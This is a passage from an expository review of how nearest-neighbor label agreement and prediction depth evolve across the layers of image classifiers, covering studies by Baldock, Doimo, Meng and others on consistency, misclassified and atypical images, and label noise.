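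The choice of k is a weaker explanation. Both groups used k = 30 and found similar curves for other values, and *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reports the same for the overlap in transformers. Still, 30 neighbors make up a tenth of a class in the ImageNet measurement but less than 1% of a class in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, so high agreement on ImageNet required a much larger share of each class to lie close together.

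### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information among them. Many versions add a class token, an extra list of numbers, tied to no patch, that the network uses to predict the class. Doimo's thesis includes measurements of a 24-block vision transformer on the same 90,000 photographs. The overlap of its class token with the true classes reached about 0.4 by block 12, leveled off near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ended at 0.75.

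So a late jump is not inevitable, even on ImageNet. But the class token has only 1,024 numbers for the whole image, while the convolutional layers have separate numbers for each position. Some of the difference between the two curves may therefore come from what Doimo measured rather than from how the networks work.

The final overlap values also do not reliably indicate which network is more accurate. The transformer ended with a lower overlap than VGG19 (0.75 against 0.80), although it classified 85% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and VGG19 only 74.2%.

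In some networks, the classes are best sorted in the middle layers. One example in the thesis is iGPT, a transformer that learned to generate images without labels. Its overlap with the true classes rose to 0.35 at layer 20 and fell to 0 by the end of the network. This makes sense if the last layers have to produce image content, which doesn't require keeping classes together.

A more recent result suggests a milder decline in classifiers. Mercier and Santin (2026), in *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines*, divided VGG-19 and a vision transformer into five stages each. At different stages, they classified CIFAR-10 images from the 100 nearest training images, using a small regression instead of a vote to combine the neighbors' labels. Accuracy usually peaked one or two stages before the end, and the drop at the last stage was larger for the transformer. They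 ran the test on the full training set only once, so small differences between stages may be noise.

### The untrained network as a baseline

Chance is too weak a baseline for judging what a network has learned. Images of the same class often have similar pixels, and a network with random weights tends to keep similar inputs close together. The network's structure can also raise label agreement. For instance, pooling layers can average over neighboring positions, which makes small shifts matter less. An untrained copy of the network includes both effects, so comparing it with the trained network isolates what training contributes.

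In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision transformers group written words by meaning when the words appear only as pictures. They drew each word on 96 background photographs and averaged the network's response to the lettering. For 384 nouns in six categories, such as animals and foods, they calculated what fraction of each noun's ten nearest neighbors belonged to its category. The fraction expected by chance is 63/383, or 0.164, because 63 of the other 383 nouns share each noun's category.

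An untrained transformer scored 0.171 near the input and 0.183 at the last layer. The last-layer score was significantly above chance (p = 0.039) in a test that shuffled the categories among words of similar length, so a network that had learned nothing would have passed a standard test for grouping words by meaning. This is probably because words in the same category look slightly alike, and the untrained network tended to place similar-looking words near each other. When two words differed by one letter, the second was among the first's ten nearest neighbors 33% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance.

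The choice of baseline changes the verdict on some trained models:

| Model | Same-category neighbors, last layer | Difference from chance | Difference from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 0.181 | +0.017 | −0.002 |
| MAE-L | 0.186 | +0.022 | +0.003 |
| DINOv3-H | 0.269 | +0.105 | +0.086 |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.308 | +0.144 | +0.125 |

All four models learned from images without labels or captions. Each seems to have learned something about the nouns' meanings if the baseline is chance, but only the two DINOv3 models do if it is the untrained network, given standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02. In these two, the score rose from the middle layers onward. The more specific relation between countries and their capitals appeared later, with capitals becoming common among their countries' nearest neighbors only at the last two depths that Gjølbye and colleagues measured. The items were words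 rather than photographs, so the results are weak evidence of where an image classifier sorts its classes.

The ImageNet measurements have no equivalent curve. Doimo's thesis describes the density peaks of an untrained ResNet152, where more than 85% of the images fall in clusters of over 1,000, but cluster size doesn't measure how many neighbors share a class. Random weights would be unlikely to produce an overlap of 0.72 with 300 classes, but similar pixels and the structure of the network could account for some of the 0.10 at layer 142.

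Baldock and colleagues plotted neighbor votes from an untrained VGG16 in a test with only horses and deer. With one unusual training method, the trained network's votes were barely more accurate than the untrained network's until the last layers. Without the untrained curve, those votes could have been mistaken for early sorting by the trained network.

### What an average hides

A curve for a whole data set may not resemble the curve for any one class. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes that detect a single ImageNet class at each layer. In one case, accuracy rose with depth apart from two small dips. In another, it reached 100% early, fell to 50% for a few layers and then kept spiking. These round figures suggest very few test images, so some of the jumps may be noise. In one model, the best layer differed from class to class.

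The same problem arises with single images, because a gradual rise in the average is no evidence that each image changes gradually. For example, two hypothetical networks could each process 1,000 images through ten layers. In the first, a different 100 images switch from an agreement of 0 to an agreement of 1 at each layer. In the second, every image gains 0.1 at each layer. Both averages rise in a straight line from 0.1 to 1.0. At layer 5, both averages are 0.5, but in the first network half of the images have an agreement of 1 and the other half have 0, while in the second every image has 0.5.

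We can infer more about single images when the average jumps sharply. In ResNet152, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.72 within a few layers. No image can gain more than 1, so at least 62% of the images must have gained agreement in those layers.

A histogram of agreement at one layer can distinguish the two invented networks. Doimo and colleagues plotted such histograms for four layers of ResNet152. At layer 142, most images had almost no neighbors from their own class, and a few had many. At layer 151, some images still had agreement near 0 while others were already near 1. This pattern looks more like the first network, where different images switch at different layers.

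Histograms do not track individual images, however. If one image loses agreement between two layers and another takes its place, the histogram stays the same. Prediction depth is measured for each image, but it gives only the layer from which the votes stay fixed. An image whose leading class rises from 10 votes to 30 in one step can have the same depth as an image whose leading class gains two votes per layer, and only their agreement profiles show the difference.

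## How the layer of settled agreement relates to accuracy and consistency

In 2021, Baldock and colleagues used prediction depth to compare images whose neighbor votes settle in early layers with images whose votes settle in late ones, using about 3,300 small image classifiers. They found that when an image's votes settled early, separately trained networks tended to agree about it and their predictions were more often correct.

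### The design of the 2021 study

The study covered three architectures. VGG16 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, and the third was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plainer design in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The MLP had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. Baldock and colleagues paired each architecture with four data sets and trained 250 networks per pairing, each time holding out a random tenth of the training images. They also trained 25 networks per pairing on all the training images. The networks reached these accuracies:

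| | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95% | 93% | 83% | 56% |
| VGG16 | 95% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| MLP | 85% | 90% | 59% | 29% |

Each image was missing from the training data of about 25 of the 250 networks, which makes it possible to study how networks treat the image when it is new to them.

An accuracy of 83% on CIFAR-10 was low even for 2021. One likely reason is that the team did not use data augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. They expected augmentation to affect some images more than others without changing the overall pattern, but they did not test this.

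### The consistency score and the consensus class

The consistency score of an image is the fraction of networks that classify it correctly after training without it. If R networks trained without image x, and $ŷ_r$ is the prediction of network r, the score is

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\{ŷ_r = y\}$$

A low score can arise in two ways: the networks may give many different answers, or they may nearly all give the same wrong one. To tell these apart, Baldock and colleagues found the consensus class $c^*(x)$, which is the most common prediction among the same networks, and calculated what fraction of them predicted it:

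$$C^*(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\{ŷ_r = c^*(x)\}$$

They call this fraction the consensus-consistency score. Three invented photographs of cats, each classified by 25 networks that had not trained on it, show the difference:

| Predictions | Consistency score | Consensus class | Consensus-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 cat, 1 dog | 0.96 | cat | 0.96 |
| 1 cat, 24 dog | 0.04 | dog | 0.96 |
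| 10 cat, 9 dog, 6 frog | 0.40 | cat | 0.40 |

The networks' predictions agree equally well on the first two photographs, but they are almost always right for one and almost always wrong for the other.

### A linear bound on agreement

For each image, Baldock and colleagues averaged the prediction depth over the networks that had not trained on it. When they plotted this average, $\bar d(x)$, against consensus-consistency, the images lay above a sloping line, roughly

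$$C^*(x) \ge 1 - a\,\bar d(x)$$

The slope a depends on the data set, and the pattern appeared in all twelve pairings. The line follows the lower edge of a cloud of points, so it is a lower limit on agreement that the team observed but did not prove. Images with a low average depth always had high agreement, while images with a high average depth usually had less but could have any amount above the line.

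The bound limits how often the networks are right, in a way that depends on whether the consensus class is the true class. If it is, the two scores are equal, so an image with a low average depth has a high consistency score. If it is not, only the networks that rejected the consensus class can be right, so the consistency score is at most $1 - C^*(x)$, and therefore at most $a\,\bar d(x)$. The networks are therefore nearly always right or nearly always wrong about an image that settles early. Baldock and colleagues observed both patterns, and the second follows from the first by this arithmetic.

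Part of the bound itself may follow from the definition of prediction depth. Suppose that the neighbors of a photograph vote "dog" at layer 4 in every network. Any network that finally predicts something else must then have a depth of at least 5 for that photograph. If the average depth is 1, at most a fifth of the networks can have predicted something else, so at least 80% agree on "dog". In general, when all the networks share the vote at layer m,

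$$C^*(x) \ge 1 - \frac{\bar d(x)}{m+1}$$

which is a linear lower bound. At layer 0 the networks do share nearly all their votes, because neighbors in raw pixels don't depend on the weights, only on which tenth of the images is missing. Baldock and colleagues did not measure how often networks share votes at later layers, so it is unclear how much of the observed slope this accounts for.

Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement scores are also slightly too high, because the same networks were used to choose the consensus class and to measure agreement with it. For example, if each of 25 networks were equally likely to predict "cat" or "dog", the more common answer would get 58% of the predictions on average. They judged that this bias does not affect their conclusions. It is largest where the networks are split, so it would not create the high agreement at low depths.

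### Early agreement on the wrong class

Networks can agree on a wrong class because they learn from nearly the same images. If a photograph of a bird against a blue sky resembles many training photographs of airplanes, its votes will probably settle early on "airplane" in most networks, and its consensus-consistency will be high. Similarly, if someone labeled an ordinary airplane "bird", the networks would agree early on "airplane", and the consistency score would count them all as wrong.

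Meng and colleagues found that one VGG16 classified a photograph of a truck without its cabin as a ship, even though the image had a very low prediction depth. They interpret the low depth as high confidence in the wrong answer. Someone judging the output by its depth alone would have trusted it.

### What depth in a single network predicts

Anyone who has 25 networks can count how many agree and does not need prediction depth to estimate agreement. A deployed network usually provides only one depth per input, so the results for single networks matter more in practice.

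Baldock and colleagues tested whether an image's prediction depth in one network could predict how much other networks agreed about it. For each pairing, they used the 25 networks that had trained on all the training images. They measured each test image's prediction depth in one network and its consensus-consistency across the other 24, so no network was used for both measurements. On average, the later an image settled in the one network, the less the other 24 agreed about it. However, the 25 networks differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance elements of training, so their agreement does not show how much a prediction depends on the choice of training images.

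Predictions that settled in earlier layers of a single network were also correct more often, in all twelve pairings. The team recorded the depth of every prediction that the 250 networks made on held-out images, and whether it was correct.

Some increase in accuracy is to be expected whenever two classifiers agree. At a depth of 0, the network agrees with the vote in raw pixels, which is right about 32% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with about 83% for ResNet18. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the network would be right in this fraction of the cases where the two agree:

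$$\frac{0.32 \times 0.83}{0.32 \times 0.83 + 0.68 \times 0.17 / 9} \approx 0.95$$

So even a poor second opinion could raise the expected accuracy from 83% to 95%. The true gain is probably smaller, because an image that misleads the pixel vote may mislead the network too. The calculation also doesn't take into account when the network reaches its answer, and it would work equally well if the second opinion came from an unrelated program.

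### Learning order and margins

The network's predictions for images with a low prediction depth also tend to settle early in training. Baldock and colleagues define an image's iteration learned as the earliest training step from which the network's prediction for it no longer changes. Despite the name, that prediction can be wrong, and the measure also applies to images the network did not train on. The average iteration learned rose with prediction depth in all four data sets.

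Both measures record a last change, one across layers and the other across training steps. An image on the border between two classes can easily change late in both, so the correlation does not require the network to process images in the order it learned them.

Two further measures describe how close an image is to such a border. The output margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. With scores of 9 for dog, 4 for cat and 1 for frog, it is 5. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that would switch the prediction. Baldock and colleagues estimated it by dividing the gap between the winning class i and each other class j by how fast that gap changes with the pixels, and taking the smallest result:

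$$\gamma(x) \approx \min_{j \ne i} \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\|\nabla_x (z_i - z_j)\|}$$

Here z stands for the class scores. If the gap is 5 and shrinks by 2.5 for each unit of change in the pixels, the estimated margin is 2.

For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, prediction depth correlated at −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and at −0.69 with that of the input margin, so images that settled early were usually farther from a change of class. Both margins include the gap between class scores, so the two correlations are not independent evidence. Both also use depths and margins averaged over 25 networks, so they do not show how closely the measures match in a single network.

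The output margin takes almost no computation, while prediction depth requires a neighbor search at every layer. Baldock and colleagues did not test whether depth helps identify errors once the output margin is known, so its practical value as a warning sign is still an open question.

### How stable are the depths?

Baldock and colleagues found similar depths across architectures as well as across random seeds. The depths matched more closely between ResNet18 and VGG16 than between VGG16 and the MLP, perhaps because the first two are both convolutional. A high correlation across a whole data set can still leave a lot of uncertainty about one image.

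Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured this uncertainty for other scores of image difficulty, including a version of the iteration learned but not prediction depth. They trained 40 copies of ResNet-20, another small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Even after they averaged each score over five networks, an image's rank among the 50,000 typically differed by 1,500 to 5,000 places (3–10%) between one set of five and another. When they split the images by average score into an easier and a harder half, the two sets of networks disagreed about 5–20% of the images. Scores from a single network would vary more, and scores for harder images generally varied most. If prediction depth behaves similarly, it will be least reliable for the unusual inputs where a warning would be most useful.

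Kwok and colleagues found in the same experiments that every pair of averaged scores correlated at more than 0.6, and that a single common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. They conclude that this weakens claims, including those of Baldock and colleagues, that a particular score is especially good at predicting others. Their comparison covered only training images, whereas the margin correlations above come from test images. Even so, a correlation of magnitude 0.7 between depth and another measure of difficulty is not surprising.

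Architecture also affects some images more than a high overall correlation suggests. For most scores, Kwok and colleagues could perfectly distinguish VGG-16 from ResNet-20 using just the eight images whose scores architecture affected most. An image's depth in one architecture may therefore poorly predict its depth in another.

### Larger and newer networks

Baldock and colleagues expected their results to hold for larger networks, larger data sets and other tasks, but left this to later work. There seem to be few direct replications. Each study below covers only part of the original design, and most replace the neighbor vote with another way of reading predictions from a layer.

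Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, computed prediction depth for ResNets with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100. They used linear probes because neighbor search required too much computation at the scale they wanted. They compared depth with a memorization score, which is the network's accuracy on an image when it has trained on that image minus its accuracy when it has not. For a network that fits all its training images, this score equals one minus the consistency score. Its correlation with depth exceeded 0.7 at every network size they compared, which supports the link between depth and consistency.

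But memorization scores clustered near 0 and 1, more so in larger networks, while prediction depths formed a single peak. As the networks grew, many images' memorization scores changed considerably while their relative depths stayed about the same. Lukasik and colleagues therefore warn against substituting one measure for the other just because the two are highly correlated.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) offers some evidence from outside image classification. It compares prediction depth with learning order in Pythia 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. With the tuned lens, a small trained adapter that turns each layer's representation into a prediction, the rank correlation between depth and the training step at which the answer settled ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. With the logit lens, which applies the model's final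 readout to earlier layers without an adapter, the correlation was negative on two of the tasks, so the relationship with learning order can depend on how researchers read the layers.

TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labeled rows, uses a method closer to the neighbor vote. Its last step weights each labeled row's label by how well that row's representation matches the new row's. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, applied this step after each of 24 layers on 272 data sets. Predictions settled later, on average, in the data sets where the model was less accurate. This agrees with the 2021 results, although it compares whole data sets rather than individual inputs.

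### Typical images as an alternative explanation

All these correlations could arise because some images are more typical than others, regardless of which layers compute the answer. A photograph that closely resembles hundreds of training photographs of its class will usually have a low depth. Networks trained on different subsets will still be trained on plenty of similar photographs, so they will give it the same label. They will probably learn it early, because many training examples push the weights in the same direction, and it will probably lie far from any border between classes.

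Experiments with human viewers give some support to this explanation. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs of household objects for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and recorded the shortest time at which most viewers could name the object. Photographs that people needed longer to recognize tended to have greater prediction depths in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The photographs people recognized quickly looked like standard examples of their class, while the difficult ones were unusual in many different ways. The match was loose, however, and a statistical model that combined prediction depth with learning speed and resistance to adversarial changes sorted the photographs into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy.

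The training set also affects what counts as typical for a network. Meng and colleagues found photographs that people struggled to classify but that closely resembled images in the training data. The network classified these photographs correctly, and the similar training images were already among their neighbors in the early layers. The neighbors' labels agreed early because the training set contained close matches, not because the photographs were clear.

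Comparing images that resemble their training classes equally well but have different depths could separate typicality from the timing of computation. If depth still predicted accuracy among these images, typicality alone could not explain the correlation. Baldock and colleagues did not report such a comparison. Even if depth did predict accuracy there, that would not show that the later layers did nothing once the votes settled. In TabPFN-3, Gong and colleagues found that the representations of rows whose predicted class had settled within the first ten layers continued to change substantially up to the last layer.

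## How misclassified and atypical images move through the layers

Neighbor label agreement follows different patterns in different misclassified images. Some have neighbors from the wrong class from the first layers onward. Others start among images of their true class and lose them in later layers, and some have neighbors from a mix of classes through most of the layers. The first kind is the hardest to notice, because without the true label these images look like easy ones that the network classified correctly.

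### Two depths for the same image

Baldock and colleagues separated these kinds of image by averaging each image's prediction depth twice, once over the networks that had trained on it and once over those that had not. The second average, the held-out depth, shows how early in the layers the neighbors match whatever the network predicts for an unfamiliar image. A network usually learns to give a training image the label that came with it, so the training depth shows how early the image's neighbors carry that label.

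The two depths can differ widely, as two invented examples illustrate. Suppose a photograph of a bird in flight has neighbors that vote "airplane" at every layer of a network that did not train on it. That network predicts "airplane", so the held-out depth is 0. A network that did train on the photograph predicts "bird", but the votes might not switch to "bird" until layer 9, which gives a training depth of 9. A photograph of an ostrich might instead have the larger held-out depth. In a network that did not train on it, the votes could be "bird" up to layer 7 and "deer" from layer 8 onward, for a held-out depth of 8. In a network that did train on it, the votes could be "bird" at every layer, for a training depth of 0.

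Baldock and colleagues plotted one depth against the other for CIFAR-10 images in ResNet18. The depths were typically similar when the consensus class was the true class, and they could be far apart when it was not. The corners of the plot gave four groups:

| Group | Held-out depth | Training depth | Birds in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | low | low | small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | low | high | birds flying against a blue sky, which resemble airplanes |
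| Ambiguous unless the label is given | high | low | ostriches |
| Ambiguous | high | high | unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

The team chose the bird photographs closest to each corner rather than picking them by hand, but the descriptions of what those birds have in common are the team's own interpretation of a few pictures. To study the votes, they took the 100 images closest to each corner, from any class. These 400 images, out of 50,000, are the extremes of a continuous range, and most images lie between them.

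### The votes in each group

For each group, Baldock and colleagues used networks that had not trained on the images. At every layer, they recorded what share of the 30 neighbors belonged to the true class and what share to the consensus class.

Easy images had the right vote at every layer, starting with the raw pixels, and the share of their neighbors from the right class rose steadily. Images that look like a different class showed much the same pattern for their consensus class, which was nearly always wrong. For example, a garden bird might have 12, 18, 25 and 30 bird neighbors out of 30 at four successive layers, while a bird in flight has the same numbers of airplane neighbors. For both images, the share of neighbors that match the network's prediction is 0.40, 0.60, 0.83 and 1.00.

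For images that are ambiguous unless the label is given, such as those of ostriches, the vote was correct in the early layers, with support from an intermediate share of the neighbors. In later layers, the consensus class won the vote. Ambiguous images had few early-layer neighbors from either the true class or the consensus class, and the early votes were often wrong. In later layers, an intermediate share of their neighbors came from the consensus class, which was the true class for a sizeable fraction of these images.

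These shares are averages over 100 images, so an intermediate value does not mean that each image had mixed neighbors.

Separately trained networks agreed much less about the two ambiguous groups than about the other two, as the groups' held-out depths would suggest. A second network can therefore help identify an ambiguous image, but probably not a bird that looks like an airplane. Mislabeled images in the data set behave like those birds.

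### From 25% to 98% on 100 images

The ostriches suggested a way to correct errors. If an image's early votes are right and the network's answer is wrong, one could return an early vote instead. Baldock and colleagues tried this on the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to the ostriches' corner. The full ResNet18 classified 25% of them correctly, while the k-NN vote at layer 4 was right for 98%. (With the raw image as layer 0, layer 4 comes after the third of the network's eight blocks.)

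Much of this gain follows from how the team chose the images. An image has a low training depth if, in networks that trained on it, its neighbors already voted for its given label at an early layer. That label is correct unless the data set contains a mistake. One image out of 45,000 can hardly change what a network's early layers learn, so the early votes should be similar in networks that did not train on it. These images were therefore likely to have the right vote at layer 4.

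The full network's low accuracy on these images also follows from how they were selected. A high held-out depth means that a vote late in the network differed from the final prediction. If the votes up to that point were for the true class, the final prediction must have been wrong. Choosing images with a high held-out depth and a low training depth therefore tends to collect images with correct early votes and wrong final predictions, even though neither is part of the criterion.

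The argument assumes that early votes hardly depend on whether the network trained on the image. That assumption could have been wrong, but the 98% figure supports it. The experiment also confirms that a network can misclassify an image even when its early representations place the image among the right neighbors. It does not show that early votes are generally better than the network's answer.

Nobody can choose images this way when a network is in use, because the training depth requires networks that have trained on the image with its label, and a new input has no label. The held-out depth alone does not separate ostriches from ambiguous images, whose early votes are poor. Baldock and colleagues gave no rule for finding the right images without labels and did not explore practical uses further. They also stated explicitly that reducing prediction depth would not be enough to make a network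 accurate.

Even a perfect rule for these 100 images would correct only 73 of them, a small number compared with the about 8,500 errors that a ResNet18 with 83% accuracy makes on 50,000 unfamiliar images.

Trusting the early vote whenever it disagrees with the network would do harm. For any layer,

$$P(\text{network right, vote wrong}) - P(\text{vote right, network wrong}) = \text{network accuracy} - \text{vote accuracy}$$

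because the cases where both are right cancel out. On CIFAR-10, the difference between ResNet18 (83%) and votes in raw pixels (32%) is 51 points. The pixel vote can correct at most the 17% of images that the network gets wrong, and in that best case it would spoil 68%. It would therefore spoil at least four right answers for each one it corrected. Votes at layer 4 are probably more accurate than votes in pixels, but a blanket switch lowers accuracy at any layer where the votes are less accurate than the network.

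### How many errors pass through the right answer

*Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) gives a broader count, using trained classifiers instead of neighbor votes. The experiments added six small classifiers to already trained networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through the computation. Only these classifiers were trained, so the networks' own predictions stayed the same.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the test images. For 16% of the test images, the final answer was wrong but at least one of the six internal classifiers was right. For the other 25% that it misclassified, all six were wrong. Across the networks and data sets in the study, at least one internal classifier was right for up to half of the errors.

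These figures are upper limits on what earlier answers could correct, because a right answer in any of six attempts counts. Some of those right answers may be luck, especially where an internal classifier was wavering between two classes. Identifying the right answers also requires the true labels.

The same work tested a rule that does not need labels. The network stops at the first internal classifier whose confidence passes a threshold, and if none does, it uses the most confident answer. With the best threshold, this raised VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 58.6% to 60.4%, or 1.8 points out of a possible 16. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.2%. Internal classifiers therefore produce right answers fairly often, but selecting answers by confidence recovers few of them.

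It is also unclear why the later layers lose these answers. For 46 Tiny ImageNet images, only the first internal classifier was right. *Shallow-Deep Networks* proposes that such images contain confusing elements, sometimes from more than one class, and that later layers respond to irrelevant fine details. Mercier and Santin, who often found the best accuracy one or two stages below the top, suggest that the last layers are too specialized for the original training task. These measurements do not directly support either explanation.

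In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (November 2026) created deliberately atypical images by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds that suited them to varying degrees. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the background became less related to the object. Accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 percentage points lower with the least related backgrounds than with the most related ones.

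Bersch and colleagues then examined 75,000 of these pictures in one vision transformer. They used the logit lens to read a class from each image patch and sorted the errors into two kinds. In "found-but-lost" errors, many patches pointed to the right object in the last layer, while in "no-detection" errors, few did. In the found-but-lost cases, the patches increasingly favored the right object toward the end of the network, but the class token, which determines the answer, moved away from it at the last layer.

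Most of the drop in accuracy on unrelated backgrounds came from no-detection errors, in which the patches showed little sign of the object. Found-but-lost errors, in which the patches contained the right answer but the network lost it, accounted for less of the drop. A method that used the patches to re-rank the candidate classes raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. It corrected 9.4 found-but-lost errors for every right answer it changed to a wrong one. The team measured this gain on the same pictures they used to develop the method, so it may be smaller on new ones.

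### Cases found by inspection

Meng and colleagues built an interactive tool, DifficultyEyes, for finding individual images that a network handles in unusual ways. They applied it to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a VGG16 with 89.93% accuracy. The tool rates each image's difficulty in three ways: how often people disagreed with the given label, based on about 50 human answers per image; the share of the image's nearest neighbors in raw pixels that have a different label; and the prediction depth.

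Meng and colleagues listed what each combination might mean:

| Pattern | Difficulty for people | Difficulty in pixels | Prediction depth | Network | Suggested interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | low | low | low | right | simple and representative image |
| 1b | low | low | low | wrong | learned features that do not fit the task, or reliance on a spurious pattern |
| 2a | low | high | low | right | simple features that fit the task well |
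| 2b | low | high | low | wrong | misleading similarity, for example in the background |
| 3a | low | low | high | right | subtle patterns needed, perhaps because of noise or unusual features |
| 3b | low | low | high | wrong | noise, outliers or unusual features |
| 4a | low | high | high | right | good use of complex features |
| 4b | low | high | high | wrong | too little training on complex features, or overfitting to less relevant ones |
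| 5a | high | high | low or high | right | lucky guess or overfitting |
| 5b | high | high | low or high | wrong | probably unavoidable error |
| 6 | high | low | low or high | right or wrong | ambiguous image, but the data do not reflect the ambiguity |

A spurious pattern, such as a blue sky behind airplanes, correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the task.

The table divides errors differently from the four groups above. Images in patterns 1b and 2b settle early on a wrong class, like the birds that resemble airplanes. In 2b, most neighbors in raw pixels already have a label other than the true one. In 1b, most of them have the true label, so the votes must turn to the wrong class within the first few layers. The table omits training depth, so it cannot separate ostriches from ambiguous images.

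The network classified one airplane with pattern 1b as a ship. The image shows the airplane directly from the side, while the airplanes among its neighbors in the pixels and early layers mostly appeared at an oblique angle. Meng and colleagues suggest that the side view hid the wings and made the airplane resemble a ship. They also point to two misclassified ships, one with a red stripe on its hull and one with a green deck on green water. They consider red patterns more typical of trucks in this data set and green patterns more typical of frogs.

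For other errors, the network settled on the wrong label only in late layers, even though people found the images easy to classify. Based on the neighbors of two airplane photographs, the team thought the network had treated the contrail as a bird's neck or leg, or as the branch the bird was sitting on.

The cats whose neighbors voted correctly in the inner layers, but whose final answer was different, resemble the ostrich group. However, test images have no training depth, so nobody can check whether these cats belong to that group. Meng and colleagues selected images whose neighbors disagreed with the prediction. This makes the pattern easier to find, because neighbors that disagree with a wrong prediction may well belong to the true class.

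Each of these images shows that a kind of error can happen, but not how often or why. The network made about 1,007 errors on the test set, and the examples illustrate only a few of them. If side views confuse the network, a count should show that it misclassifies airplanes seen from the side more often than other airplanes. If a contrail led to the answer "bird", erasing it should often change the answer. Meng and colleagues describe their tool as a way to start exploring and say that their explanations need further tests.

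### When the neighbors support the error

People sometimes show a network's nearest training examples as evidence for its answer, but these can be misleading when the network is confidently wrong. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) searched for neighbors of Tiny ImageNet photographs using two kinds of representation from near the end of a ResNet-18. One was the raw output of the last hidden layer. The other listed how much each number in that output contributed to the predicted class's score, according to their own method.

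The network classified a picket fence as a space heater with 0.90 confidence. The four nearest training images were all space heaters when distance was measured by contributions, perhaps because the heaters' grilles resemble the slats of a fence. Two of the four nearest were picket fences when distance was measured by raw outputs. Caicedo and colleagues conclude that neighbors from a single class support a prediction only if the prediction is right.

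Part of the problem comes from calculating the contributions for the predicted class. When the network mistakes an image for a space heater, the contributions reflect what makes it look like a space heater, which helps explain why its nearest neighbors are space heaters. But ordinary representations can also place a misclassified image among neighbors from the wrong class, as they do with the birds that look like airplanes.

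Caicedo and colleagues also argue that mixed neighbors signal a likely error. They measured purity, which they define as the share of neighbors whose label matches the network's prediction. With eight neighbors, purity averaged 0.713 for contributions and 0.654 for raw outputs. They say misclassified images lower the average for contributions because these images attract neighbors from the wrongly predicted class. But such neighbors would raise purity under their definition. Their explanation makes sense only if they compared the neighbors' labels with the true label. In that case, the averages cannot show that low purity would reveal errors in use, when the true label is unknown.

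Neighbors near the output may also add little information beyond the network's own confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studied how to detect confident errors in ImageNet classifiers. Shin and Kim scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen error. Comparing an image with training examples of its predicted class, instead of with all training examples, improved this score by 5.6 percentage points in one vision transformer. When they combined the distances with the network's confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. Their explanation is that the confidence already reflects how well the last hidden layer separates the classes.

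A different use of neighbors did help detect errors. Shin and Kim removed the 512 directions in which the representations varied most, then used the remaining directions to measure how far an image was from correctly classified training examples of its predicted class. An image can be unusual for that class in these directions even when the network is confident. Adding this distance to the confidence ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 test settings. The improvement was often small, but it was larger for networks whose confidence predicted errors poorly. Because the method uses only distances to examples of the predicted class, and only at the last hidden layer, the result does not rule out that neighbor labels at earlier layers could help detect errors.

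### Rare images and noisy labels

A training image may be mislabeled if its neighbors don't share its label. One Tiny ImageNet photograph in the *NObSP* experiments was labeled "rugby ball", but the network predicted "seashore" and the neighbors were mostly beach scenes. Caicedo and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong. The same result could also occur with a correct label, for example if the photograph showed a small ball on a wide beach.

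In the networks Baldock and colleagues studied, mislabeled images looked much like correctly labeled images that resembled another class, and rare kinds of image looked much like unclear photographs. An automatic data-cleaning program that deletes training images because of their neighbors' labels could therefore delete the rare kinds along with the noise. Baldock and colleagues warn that this would be unfair to rare subgroups, which a network needs to see in training to handle well. In 2021 they called dealing with noisy labels without this bias an open challenge.

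Rare kinds of image within a class have the same limit as rare classes, because there are too few of them to fill a list of 30 neighbors. Suppose a training set has 5,000 birds, ten of which are ostriches photographed from behind, and these ten lie closer to one another than to anything else. With k = 30, each has nine ostriches among its neighbors. If the other 21 are deer and horses, its agreement with the label "bird" is 0.3. A blurred photograph of a sparrow could also score 0.3, with nine birds scattered among its 30 neighbors. A rule that deletes every image scoring below 0.4 would remove both, and each deleted ostrich would leave the others with fewer neighbors of their own kind.

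In this example, a smaller k would separate the two. With k = 9, each ostrich has an agreement of 1.0, while the blurred sparrow stays near 0.3. This works only if the rare images form a tight cluster. If the ostriches are scattered among the deer and horses, their neighbors' labels look like noise at any k, and someone has to look at the photographs to tell the two cases apart.

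## Experiments with adversarial images

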